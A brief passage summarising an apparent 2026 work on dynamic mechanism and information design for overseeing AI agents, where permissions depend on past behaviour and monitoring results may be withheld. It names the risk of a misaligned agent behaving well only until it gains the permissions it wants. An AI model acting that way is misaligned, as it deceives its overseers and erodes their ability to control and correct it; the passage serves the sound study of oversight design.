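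*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to repeated interactions, in which an agent's behavior today affects its permissions tomorrow. The prospect of more freedom can then encourage good behavior, and it is not always best to show the agent everything that monitoring has found. But a misaligned agent may behave well only until it has the permissions it wants. The overseer must therefore be able to withdraw them later, and the agent must lose more by losing them than it could gain by misbehaving once.
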